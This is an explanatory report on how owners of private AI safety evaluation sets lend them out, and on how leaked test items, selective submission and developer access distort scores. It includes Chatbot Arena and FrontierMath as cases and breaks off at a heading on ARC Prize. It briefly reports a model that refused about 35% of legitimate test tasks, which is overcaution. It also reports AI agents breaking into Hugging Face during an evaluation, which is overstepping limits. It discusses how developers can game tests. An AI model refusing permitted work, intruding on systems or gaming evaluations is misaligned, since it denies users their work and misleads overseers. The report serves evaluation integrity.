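# Sharing Private AI Safety Evaluation Sets Through Trusted Intermediaries

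## Private evaluation sets and the reasons for lending them

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation set consists of the test's items, which are its questions, prompts or tasks, and the answers or grading rules. Many sets are free for anyone to download, but the owner of a private evaluation set does not publish its items. Owners of private sets often still want other people to use their sets, and they have tried several ways of lending them, some of which depend on a third party that both sides trust.

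The set owner controls the evaluation set and decides who may use it. The model developer built the model under test and holds its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The evaluator runs the test and grades the outputs, and may be the set owner, the developer or a third party. An intermediary is a body that both the owner and the user trust to hold the set, decide on access, run the test or pass on the results.

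### What a set contains and what it measures

A small biosecurity group might write 500 questions about laboratory work with dangerous bacteria, each with a correct answer and a marking rule. An evaluator puts the questions to a model and marks each output 1 or 0. The score is the percentage of questions the model gets right, so a model with 310 correct answers scores 62%.

An evaluation takes more than a list of questions. As Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues describe in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, someone also has to work out how a given harm could come about, turn that into questions a model test can answer, and choose a method of elicitation, that is, a way to draw out the model's best performance through careful prompting or tools. Two evaluators who use the same 500 questions but different prompts can get different scores.

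Tests of dangerous capability assess whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines such a test by a threshold, a level of ability that would make severe harm possible. Evaluators use proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful act, to estimate how close a model is to the threshold. The 500 bacteria questions are proxy tasks. Tests of harmful behaviour measure what the model tends to do, which researchers call its propensity. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that is able to teach someone to make a bioweapon but refrains. A behaviour set might consist of 500 requests for help with crimes, and the score would be the share the model complies with.

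The same question can serve either purpose, depending on which version of the model receives it. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and add filters around the models. If the evaluator sends the bacteria questions to the version that customers use, a low score may mean only that the model refused. To measure knowledge, the evaluator needs a model that refuses nothing, which *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls a pre-mitigation model. Refusals already interfere with testing. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators who ran a test of long computer tasks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reported that it refused about 35% of them, flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and handed over to an older model mid-task. Even when a pre-mitigation model scores low, current tests cannot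 rule out a given harmful capability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Why owners keep their sets private

Contamination is the reason that applies to nearly every set. If the 500 questions, or close variants of them, get into a model's training data, the model's 62% score may reflect memory. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which such exposure inflated scores. Questions can leak without bad intent or even publication. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey which estimated that researchers had passed 4.7 million test items to OpenAI's models just by evaluating the models through services whose terms allowed reuse of the data.

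A developer who knows the test can also tune a model to it without training on the items. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars detected the official test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the length of the drive. They add that an AI developer would find it easier to game a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

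Some test items are information hazards, which makes them dangerous to publish regardless of how publication affects scores. A good question about growing a pathogen reveals which step is hard, and the answer key reveals how to get past it. Thurnherr and colleagues note that such tests can draw on classified data, but warn against overstating this, because much of the work on biological risk covers topics such as general laboratory troubleshooting and needs no security clearance.

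Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their tests private. Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft Research write that AI companies do not always share their internal tests, partly because the tests are part of the "secret sauce" that lets their models outperform others.

How much secrecy a set needs depends on which of these worries its owner has. A developer's employee who reads an item and forgets it does not contaminate a model, but may still be a problem if the item is hazardous or the developer competes with the owner. Contamination is also easier to repair than the release of hazardous instructions, because the owner can write new questions but cannot recall instructions once they are published.

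### Why lend them at all

A private evaluation set is safest when nobody uses it, but then it measures nothing. One argument for lending it is comparability. If one developer reports 62% on its own biology test and another reports 48% on a different one, nobody can tell which model knows more. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, says that self-reported scores often differ in the choice of data and in the prompting, so they can't be compared like for like. Shared standards can't yet solve this problem. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Running a single set the same way on every model avoids much of the problem.

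Lending also saves expert labour. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, reports that few people still combine deep knowledge of a field like biosecurity with skill in eliciting a model's abilities. If each of the 500 questions took a specialist three hours to write and check, one set would take 1,500 hours, and five developers who each built their own would use 7,500 hours of these specialists' time.

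The remaining argument concerns honesty. Thurnherr and colleagues see a conflict of interest wherever AI companies write, run or interpret tests of their own products, especially when regulators rely on the results. The Forum, which represents those companies, also accepts outside testing as a complement to internal testing. It says outsiders can repeat a developer's test to confirm the result, or use their own methods to check whether the safety claim still holds.

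### Four ways to use a private set on someone else's model

| Arrangement | Who can read the 500 items | Who holds the weights | Whose good conduct matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator sends the items to the developer's service | Set owner and developer; the answer key stays with the owner | Developer | Developer |
| The owner gives the set to the developer | Set owner and developer, answer key included | Developer | Developer |
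| The developer gives the model to the set owner | Set owner | Developer and set owner | Set owner |
| Set and model meet in a third place | Set owner, and the intermediary unless protected hardware shuts it out | Developer, and the intermediary with the same exception | Intermediary, or the makers and operators of the hardware |

Evaluators usually send the items to the developer's service through its API, the programming interface that customers' software uses to reach a model. The developer's computers receive each question in plain text, because the model could not answer it otherwise, and they also produce the outputs. The owner keeps the answer key, but a developer with biologists on its staff could write its own.

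Owners who use this route usually ask for zero data retention, the developer's promise not to store the prompts and outputs that pass through its service. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Zero data retention requires OpenAI's prior approval and does not cover the interfaces for batch jobs or for OpenAI's own evaluation tool. OpenAI can also withdraw the option for particular models and customers to investigate or prevent severe risks, and its staff may then read whatever its classifiers flag as a possible violation. That could include a private evaluation set, since the classifiers ought to flag five hundred questions about dangerous bacteria.

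Anthropic's data retention terms are stricter for its most capable models. *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention of 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models. A temporary exception lets eligible customers use zero retention on the Fable models for their own internal business applications, but an outside safety test may not count as one. ARC Prize requires zero data retention agreements from every developer it tests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified evaluations on Claude Fable 5 to avoid exposing its private questions to the retention rule.

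Both companies say they want to keep data because some misuse only shows up across many requests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a way to look for such misuse while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. Automated systems search the content for patterns, and OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of an alert. This would help a set owner, if it works as OpenAI describes. But Bucknall and colleagues doubted in 2025 that an evaluator could verify any zero-retention promise, and Trask and colleagues point out that even an honest developer with a contract and a no-logging system can accidentally leak test data into training.

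In the second arrangement, the owner gives the developer the 500 questions and the key. The developer can then test the version without safeguards before release, as often as it likes, and never has to share that version outside the company. This is an advantage for hazardous capability tests. The drawback is that more people at the developer can read the questions and key, and the owner learns only what the developer chooses to report. Using the borrowed set makes the score more comparable with other companies' scores, but the developer is still evaluating its own model.

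Giving the model to the group that holds the evaluation set protects the questions but exposes the model's weights. This is easy with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The biosecurity group can download the model and run it on its own machines, so no outsider sees the questions. Outsiders must then trust the group to run the test properly. Developers of closed models have good reasons to refuse to share their weights, which cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce and which a thief could use without any safeguards. Trask and colleagues knew of no case in which an outside evaluator had received a frontier model's weights in readable form to protect a test.

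The remaining option is to run the test in a third place. In the simplest version, an intermediary receives both the model and the 500 questions, runs the test on its own computers, and returns the score. Both sides must trust the intermediary, because it can read everything. Protected hardware (a secure enclave, which keeps even the machine's operator from reading its memory) can reduce the trust required, and Google DeepMind and its partners tried this in 2026. With cryptography, the owner and developer can compute the result jointly by exchanging scrambled data, and neither sees the other's secret, although current systems assume that both know the model's architecture. Rajore and colleagues measured the speed of these methods with Llama 2 7B, a small open model. At their speeds, 500 items would take about 27 seconds on an intermediary's ordinary machine, hardly longer on protected hardware,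 and an hour and 42 minutes with the cryptographic method, which would also send about 19 terabytes between the two parties. They call this tractable, but it looks much less so for a model hundreds of times larger.

### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues use set notation to define the difficulty behind all four arrangements. A model developer M and an evaluator E each have a private set of information, P_M and P_E, that they want to keep from the other. R_E is the information the evaluator needs from the developer, and R_M is the information the developer needs from the evaluator. A privacy problem exists when one side needs something that the other wants to hide. It becomes a mutual privacy problem when this happens in both directions, so that P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty. "Information" here includes access to a model and assurances about how the other side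 behaves.

For the biosecurity group, P_E contains the 500 questions, the key and perhaps the marking method. P_M contains the model's weights, its training data and the version without safeguards. The first overlap arises because the evaluator needs the version without safeguards for a capability test. The evaluator also needs to know exactly which version it tested, because the developer could otherwise release a different one.

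The second is less direct, because the developer has no need to read the questions. It wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed bounds and handling its access securely. The easiest way to get that assurance is to watch what the evaluator sends, which includes the questions.

Under voluntary agreements, the developer has more bargaining power because it can walk away from terms it dislikes. Bucknall and colleagues find that most proposals for secure outside testing protect the developer's secrets but neglect the evaluator's. They also address Anthropic's statement, made after one outside audit, that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour had it known their approach in detail. They reply that developers can give evaluators more access and information instead, and that independence is worth some wasted effort. This seems right for a fixed list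 of questions, where a developer could add little more than advice on prompting. It is less convincing for open-ended probing of an unfamiliar system.

### What an intermediary can do

As one remedy, Bucknall and colleagues propose a neutral intermediary that sees the full evaluation, makes the necessary checks, and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and the intermediary would have to be trustworthy. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that third-party testers that depend on developers' fees have a reason to keep developers happy, and the same concern applies to intermediaries.

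The work divides into six jobs, which several bodies can share. Custody means storing the 500 questions and the key securely and limiting who can open them. Vetting means deciding who may borrow them and for what purpose. The Frontier Model Forum wants outside assessors to prove they can handle sensitive access before receiving it, and an owner of hazardous questions could reasonably ask the same of a developer.

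Whoever runs the test fixes the settings, sends the questions to the model and records its version. The grader then checks the outputs against the answer key. If a model without safeguards has answered correctly, its outputs need as much protection as the key. A grader who knows the subject will also notice bad questions, which matters more for a private set than for a public one because outside critics can't examine the private questions.

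Anyone reporting results must decide how much to reveal. The rules of *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, are a useful model. Outsiders receive only aggregate scores, not results for single items. Each run is tied to a fixed version of the data, code, prompts and grading model, so that an auditor can later establish what happened.

The last job is replacing questions that have leaked or that too many models have processed. For this, the biosecurity group needs a reserve of, say, 100 questions of the same difficulty that it has never sent to anyone. The reserve can also reveal contamination. If a model scores 62% on the original 500 questions and 45% on the reserve, it was probably trained on some of the original questions. But if the group runs this check through a developer's service, the developer receives the reserve questions too, and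 the group must write more.

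## How leaked test questions change a model's score

A leaked test question affects a model's score only if a developer trains the model on it or uses it to choose between versions of the model. The size of the change depends mostly on how heavily the developer uses the leaked questions. The direction depends on what the test measures. A leak usually makes a model look safer on a test of refusals and more dangerous on a test of hazardous knowledge.

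### Routes from the test to the model

The simplest way for test questions to enter a model's training data is through a published copy. Developers build training data from very large collections of web pages, and *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, lists three ways for test questions to get in: web pages that quote them, synthetic data generated from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include them. The K2 team searched their training data for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in any of 208 benchmarks. Matching documents made up at most 0.026% of any part of the data, and the team removed those that matched the 18 benchmarks on which they report results.

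If a copy of a private test set gets onto the web, even an honest developer can't run that search, because they don't have the test and won't know what to filter out. The owner could in principle give developers hashes, which are codes computed from short passages that don't show the text itself. The K2 team's index already stores its benchmark text this way.

Data cleaning can increase the share of leaked test questions in training data. Developers often score documents with a quality classifier and keep only the highest-scoring ones. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a suite of English and French models, reports a test in which benchmark items were hidden among ordinary documents. The classifiers that make training most efficient also tended to rank the benchmark items highest. If a developer uses one popular classifier to keep the top 5% of documents, a leaked item becomes about 20 times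 as likely to appear in a batch of training text, because the classifier keeps it while removing 19 in 20 of the other documents.

The filters don't catch paraphrases. The K2 team say their search won't find a reworded or translated item. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions, forum discussions and text generated by other models can also point towards an answer after someone has deleted the original question.

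For a private set, the more obvious worry is that the developer stores the questions sent to its model. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) warned in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* that a developer could use the questions it receives through its API for further training. Stored questions don't affect the score unless someone moves the logs into a training set, but that person may do so months later without knowing that the logs contain a test.

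Developers can also tune a model to a test on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared three tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on six benchmarks. The first copy was tuned on 15,000 ordinary reasoning examples and averaged 42.47%. The second was tuned on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three repetitions of all six complete benchmarks, 13,735 examples in all, and averaged 53.27%. The third was tuned on 1.2 million ordinary examples and averaged 61.18%. Training on the leaked benchmarks therefore gave a little over half of the improvement that came from using 80 times as much ordinary data.

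This kind of tuning can happen by accident, because people who write safety training data and safety tests borrow from the same public collections. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports that its training data, meant to teach models to refuse in a psychologically informed way, contained 37 of the 440 base prompts in SORRY-Bench, a public refusal test.

Repeated submissions can distort a score more subtly, because the developer needs no copy of the test items. If a developer can submit as many versions of a model as it likes, see a score for each, and keep the best scorer, it selects for whatever the test happens to reward, including luck. Suppose 27 versions of a model all have a true compliance rate of 5% on harmful requests, and each takes the same 1,000-item test. If they comply on different items, luck alone will give the best version a measured rate of about 3.7%.

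Test material can also get out through theft or intrusion. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as the evaluation group METR reported that August.

### How large a dose it takes

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, measured how a model's score changes with the number of copies of a test in its training text. They trained small language models from scratch, with between 34 million and 344 million weights, and mixed in copies of the 5,000-problem test portion of MATH, a collection of competition problems with worked solutions. Each model trained on a fixed number of copies: 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100 and so on, up to 3,162. The researchers then had every model write out solutions and checked the final answers.

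Training on up to 10 copies of the test made almost no difference to the score, but at around 100 copies the score jumped to its maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies make up about 2% of all its training text (140 million tokens out of roughly 6.9 billion), far more than the traces the K2 team found. When the researchers changed either the wording or the numbers in the problems and kept the other the same, scores fell back to about zero regardless of the number of copies, because the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics from them.

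The models' loss, which measures how improbable they find the correct text, reacted much sooner. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)),

where C is the computation spent on training, R is the number of copies, and E is the loss that would remain however much computation one spent. E was 3.594 with no copies and 0.0347 with 316. With a single copy, almost all the models already had a lower loss on the test than 3.594, a level that no amount of clean training should beat. This relies on extending the curve to infinity, and the researchers note that it may contradict earlier work on whether models memorise text they have met only once. Still, it suggests that a leak too small to alter the score can show up in a model's probabilities. The developer can inspect those, while an outside evaluator who works through an API often can't.

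Memorised solutions turned out to be fragile, because the model has to reproduce the text token by token and can make an error at any point. If the loss per token levels off at E, the chance of reproducing T tokens without an error falls roughly as e^(−E(T−1)). When E is 0.05, that chance is 64% for 10 tokens and under 1% for 100. In heavily contaminated models, E is close to zero and the model can recite solutions of any length.

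A model is less able to recite memorised solutions when its output is more random. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Accuracy fell less on short solutions. With 316 copies of the test in its training data, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and nearly all of it at 400 tokens. An evaluator could therefore check a suspicious maths score by rerunning the test at a higher temperature, but this would probably work less well on refusals, which may be only a sentence long.

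Schaeffer and colleagues caution that their thresholds may not carry over to large models. Bigger models in their experiment gained more from the same number of copies, while further training on fresh text diluted the effect. There is also evidence that larger models can do more with leaked questions than recite the answers. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many reworded duplicates of test items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers had tried hard to filter them out. Tuning models on such duplicates raised scores on MuSR, a reasoning test, by up to 22 percentage points, while scores on a control test stayed flat. Tuning on a realistic number of duplicates also raised scores on held-out items from the same benchmark, which means the models had become better at that kind of question.

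Finding a leak in a finished model is harder than creating one in an experiment. In 2024, Xu and colleagues looked for leaks in 31 models using two collections of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. Both collections have a training portion, which developers may train on, and a test portion, which they shouldn't. They gave each model the beginning of a problem and its solution, and checked whether it produced exactly the next five tokens. They then repeated this with versions that ChatGPT had reworded. In their worked example, a model got 38.47% of the continuations right on the original and 21.52% on the rewordings, a relative fall of 44%. A large fall suggests that the model has memorised the original wording. Comparing the falls on the training and test portions cancels out much of the bias that rewording introduces.

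About half of the models showed signs of having trained on the training portion. The evidence that they had trained on the test portions was weaker. Qwen-1.8B, for instance, completed every sampled run in 223 problems from the GSM8K training portion but in only 25 from the MATH test portion. Trask and colleagues cite the study as strong evidence that benchmark data leaked into roughly half the models, which is fair only if leakage includes material published for training.

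The method can also miss a leak if a model has trained on both portions, because comparing them then shows nothing. Aquila2-34B, whose developers had accidentally exposed it to the whole GSM8K test portion, did badly on the five-token check because it kept producing "The answer is" where the original has a row of symbols. The check also feeds part of the reference solution to the model, so owners of a private set who run it through a developer's service give that developer some of the answer key.

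### Chatbot Arena and unequal access to the test

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, sends its test prompts to the developers' own services, so each developer sees the prompts its models receive. Some developers' models were tested far more often than others'. Visitors to the platform type a prompt, see the outputs of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The platform turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each AI model i has a strength π_i and beats model j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j).

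LMSYS (2024), which then ran the platform, published a policy that let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels. The developer would receive the rating privately, along with a sample of up to 20% of the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited the results using combined records of 2 million match-ups covering 243 models. Many of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

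*The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private versions of Meta's models on the Arena platform shortly before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, 10 from Google between January and March, and none from academic labs. The abstract of the paper's later conference version no longer names Meta, but says the company then made one model public, which took second place. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this model was customised to optimise for human preference.

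Singh and colleagues argue that private testing inflates scores even when nobody tunes anything. If a developer submits several versions and publishes the best, its expected score is higher than that of any single entry. They give inconsistent estimates of the increase, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replied that both the simulation and its result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary, and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

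Cohere also tested this on the real platform by submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the organisers that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the difference is noise because the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. That is true, but a developer with many entries can benefit from noise by keeping the best score. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical entries would score about 20 points too high at that number of votes, which is close to the gap between these two copies.

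Arena has a better argument in *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical note on the simulation. New votes keep arriving after a model's release, so a lucky early score matters less over time. Arena also says there that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That seems reasonable for a popularity ranking, but it is less reassuring for a safety test, where the version that does best on the test items may be no safer in use. Willison complained that Arena's first responses did not address the main point, that developers could try dozens of models and leave the bad scores unpublished.

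The unequal access to prompts is closer to an ordinary leak. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the platform's test data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. They based these estimates on each developer's share of match-ups. Each prompt goes to two models, so different developers' shares can include the same prompts. Developers received more data when they had more models on the platform. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. Developers that serve their own models see every prompt sent to those models, but those that rely on another company's servers may have to request the 20% sample.

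Arena disputed the figures and said that open models made up 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding its 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

Old prompts are useful to a developer because users repeat them. In Cohere's records, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January 2025, or about 9% counting near-duplicates. To see what training on such data could do, the researchers tuned three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion weights, keeping the amount of training the same but varying the share of Arena data. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the platform, with GPT-4o as the judge.

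| Share of Arena data in the tuning mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while general knowledge slipped a little. Arena objected that ArenaHard has no human votes and isn't representative of the live platform. Singh and colleagues point to a 98.6% correlation between the two, but that figure is for models in general and might not hold for a model tuned on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that training on this data improves results on similar prompts, but how many places the tuned model would gain on the live leaderboard is unknown.

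Singh and colleagues recommended a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private versions, for example three at a time. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, instead lets all developers test multiple versions, as capacity allows. A model tested before release keeps a "preliminary" score until enough fresh votes come in. This deals with lucky scores but does little about developers' access to test data, because Arena still shares conversations from those tests with them to help them improve their models. An intermediary that lends out a private safety set can't count on a stream of fresh prompts from the public, so it has more need to limit runs and to publish how many each developer has had.

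### Safer on one test, more dangerous on another

Suppose a model complies with 5% of the 1,000 harmful requests in a test set, which is 50 violations. If 30% of the requests leak and the developer trains the model to refuse all of them, it will still comply with 5% of the other 700, which is 35 violations. The measured violation rate falls to 3.5%, making the model look safer than it is.

The same leak raises the score on the biosecurity group's 500 questions, making a model look more dangerous than it is. If a model truly knows the answers to 45% of the questions and has memorised 30% of the set, it answers all of the leaked questions and 45% of the rest, and scores 61.5%. With a true rate p and a leaked share f, the refusal test shows (1 − f)p and the knowledge test shows (1 − f)p + f. The refusal test understates the true rate by fp, here 1.5 points, and the knowledge test overstates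 it by f(1 − p), here 16.5 points.

An inflated knowledge score may lead a developer to add safeguards that the model doesn't need, which costs money and delays the release but errs on the side of caution. A refusal score that makes the model look safer than it is can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The change in the refusal score is also much smaller, so it is easier to miss.

Refusal tests are also easier to spoil, because a developer needs only the questions. Xu and colleagues distinguish leaks of the question alone from leaks of the question with its answer. A hard question about pathogens is of limited use to anyone who doesn't know the answer, but the right response to a harmful request is nearly always to decline, so the stored traffic from a single test contains everything a developer needs for tuning. Withholding the answer key therefore protects a knowledge test much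 better than a refusal test.

Leaked questions can sometimes lower a model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge. A developer that wants a low score could train the model to refuse the leaked questions or get them wrong. Ordinary safety training might have the same effect if its examples of what to refuse include hazardous test questions.

The evidence on leaked refusal prompts is suggestive at best. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guardrail models, which screen prompts for harm, on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones that the researchers wrote. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy but was 57.2 points less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones. Contamination could explain the drop, but so could difficulty, since the public prompts were openly harmful and the new ones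 hid their purpose in context. In *PsychoSafe*, the tuned model did well on prompts like those in its training data, but it refused only 17.0% of harmful prompts worded like harmless ones, while the original model refused 59.0%. The 37 overlapping prompts can't explain that gap. Narrow training can make a refusal score misleading even when very few items have leaked.

### Canary strings and reserve sets as detectors

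A canary string is a unique piece of text, usually a long random code, that a test's owner adds to its files. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) describes two uses. Developers can search their training data for the string and delete any file that contains it. If a model produces the string, it has almost certainly trained on the file. BIG-Bench, a large public benchmark, includes such strings.

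Canary strings work only if developers look for them, and a developer that wants to cheat can delete them. Someone who quotes or paraphrases a single question on a forum will also leave the string out. The strings don't suit service traffic very well either. An evaluator could add the string to every prompt, which would help an honest developer keep the logs out of training, but the developer could then identify exactly which requests belong to the test.

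Canary strings make more sense where the owner hands the whole set to a developer. An owner with several borrowers could put a different string in each copy, and would then know whose copy had leaked if a string turned up on the web or in a model's output. But a model's failure to produce a string is very weak evidence that no copy leaked.

Comparing a model's scores on used and reserve questions doesn't require the developer's cooperation. For knowledge tests, a small reserve set can be enough. In the biosecurity example, the model scores 61.5% on the 500 used questions and 45% on the 100 reserve questions, a difference of 16.5 points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would typically vary by chance, is about 5.4 points. A difference about three times the standard error would rarely occur by chance.

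The refusal test is much less favourable. Give the owner 1,000 used items with a violation rate of 3.5% and 1,000 reserve items with the true 5%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.035 × 0.965 / 1,000 + 0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.009,

or 0.9 points. The gap of 1.5 points is about 1.7 standard errors, and the usual bar for a finding is 1.96. An owner who ran this comparison would miss the leak about six times in ten. To have an 80% chance of catching it (statisticians call this 80% power), the owner needs

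n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.035 × 0.965 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.015² ≈ 2,800

items in each set. That means writing 2,800 extra prompts only to check on the first 2,800.

Even this number generously assumes that the model refuses every leaked item. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that models don't always answer leaked questions correctly, and they may not always refuse leaked items either. If training removes only half of the violations on the leaked items, the violation rate on the used set is 4.25%, and the owner needs about 12,300 items in each set. But the distortion is also smaller in that case, so missing it matters less.

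Adding more items won't help if the leak also raises the score on the reserve items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* found gains on held-out items of the same benchmark, which suggests that tuning on used items can raise the reserve score. The gap between the used and reserve scores then shrinks, and the owner may conclude that nothing leaked when both scores are too high. The paper recommends reporting results on a control benchmark from the same field, and drawing items from a growing pool so that duplicates have less time to spread. For a refusal test, the control might be a second set of harmful requests written by different people in a different style. If the model does well on the owner's used and reserve prompts but badly on the control, the owner has reason to suspect narrow tuning.

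A gap can also appear without a leak if the reserve items happen to be harder. The owner can guard against this by writing all the items together and choosing the reserve at random. Epoch AI, the research group behind the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, has held back some of its problems for this sort of comparison. The owner can also test both sets on an open-weight model that finished training before the items were written, running it on its own computers so that no questions are exposed. If that model shows the same gap, the likely cause is difficulty.

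## FrontierMath and ARC-AGI: who may see the answers

FrontierMath and ARC-AGI measure capability, not safety. However, the disputes over who could see their questions are unusually well documented, and an owner who lends out a safety test faces the same problems. FrontierMath consists of several hundred mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours, and sometimes days, to solve. ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzles and games that ordinary people can solve without training. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns most of it, and its own models are tested on it. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies but doesn't let them see its hidden puzzles.

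### OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its sponsor. On December 20, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model, and reported that it had solved 25.2% of the problems. The best earlier result was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch then updated its paper to disclose OpenAI's support, but did not explain what OpenAI had received in return.

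In January 2025, after contributors and other researchers had complained, Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

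Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's involvement. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post by the user Meemi, argued that most contributors expected the questions and answers to stay fully private, with only Epoch running the test. The Decoder, citing the post, reports that more than 60 mathematicians still did not know after the o3 announcement. They had signed agreements to keep their own problems confidential, unaware that OpenAI could read them.

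Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, admitted that this was a mistake. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quotes him as saying that Epoch was "contractually limited" in what it could say and should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI later added that the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. It needed permission only to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement but received only shortly before o3. The contract therefore doesn't explain why many contributors weren't told that an AI company was paying.

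Epoch defended the deal itself by arguing that good problems are expensive. It had approached several funders before OpenAI, which supplied both money and technical expertise. Epoch also argued that clients usually own the work they commission. That is true, but most readers of a benchmark score assume that the company being scored doesn't have the answer key.

### The promise not to train on the problems

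Besiroglu said OpenAI's promise not to train on FrontierMath was a verbal agreement, and maintained that the benchmark's integrity was intact. In reply to critics, OpenAI denied using FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 in any way, or training on data derived from or inspired by the problems.

The wider denial also covers the kind of selection that Chatbot Arena allowed. Meemi had heard second-hand that OpenAI used the problems for validation. That could mean choosing between versions of a model or measuring a finished one, and OpenAI openly did the latter. Defenders also pointed out that contributors had only started writing the problems around September 2024, which left little time to use them on o3. This argument is reasonable for o3 but does not apply to later models.

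Nobody has published evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, but nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it kept it. Elliot Glazer, who led the project at Epoch, believed the o3 score was accurate but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-back problems. Those problems weren't ready when OpenAI announced the score.

OpenAI would receive the statements of the 50 held-back problems but not the solutions. A model that had memorised the other solutions should do worse on these 50. OpenAI could still pay mathematicians to solve them, but that would take a lot of specialist time and would be hard to explain as an accident.

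Fifty problems are enough to expose crude cheating but little else. Suppose a model solves 25.2% of the 250 problems OpenAI can fully see. With no contamination and equal difficulty, it should solve 12 or 13 of the 50. The difference is statistically significant by the usual standard only if the model solves 7 or fewer. A model that had merely memorised old answers, and whose real ability was closer to the earlier record of 2%, would solve about one and clearly fail the check. But if training had raised the model's score on the 250 from 18% to 25%, it would most likely solve more than 7 of the 50 and pass.

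### ARC Prize's three sets

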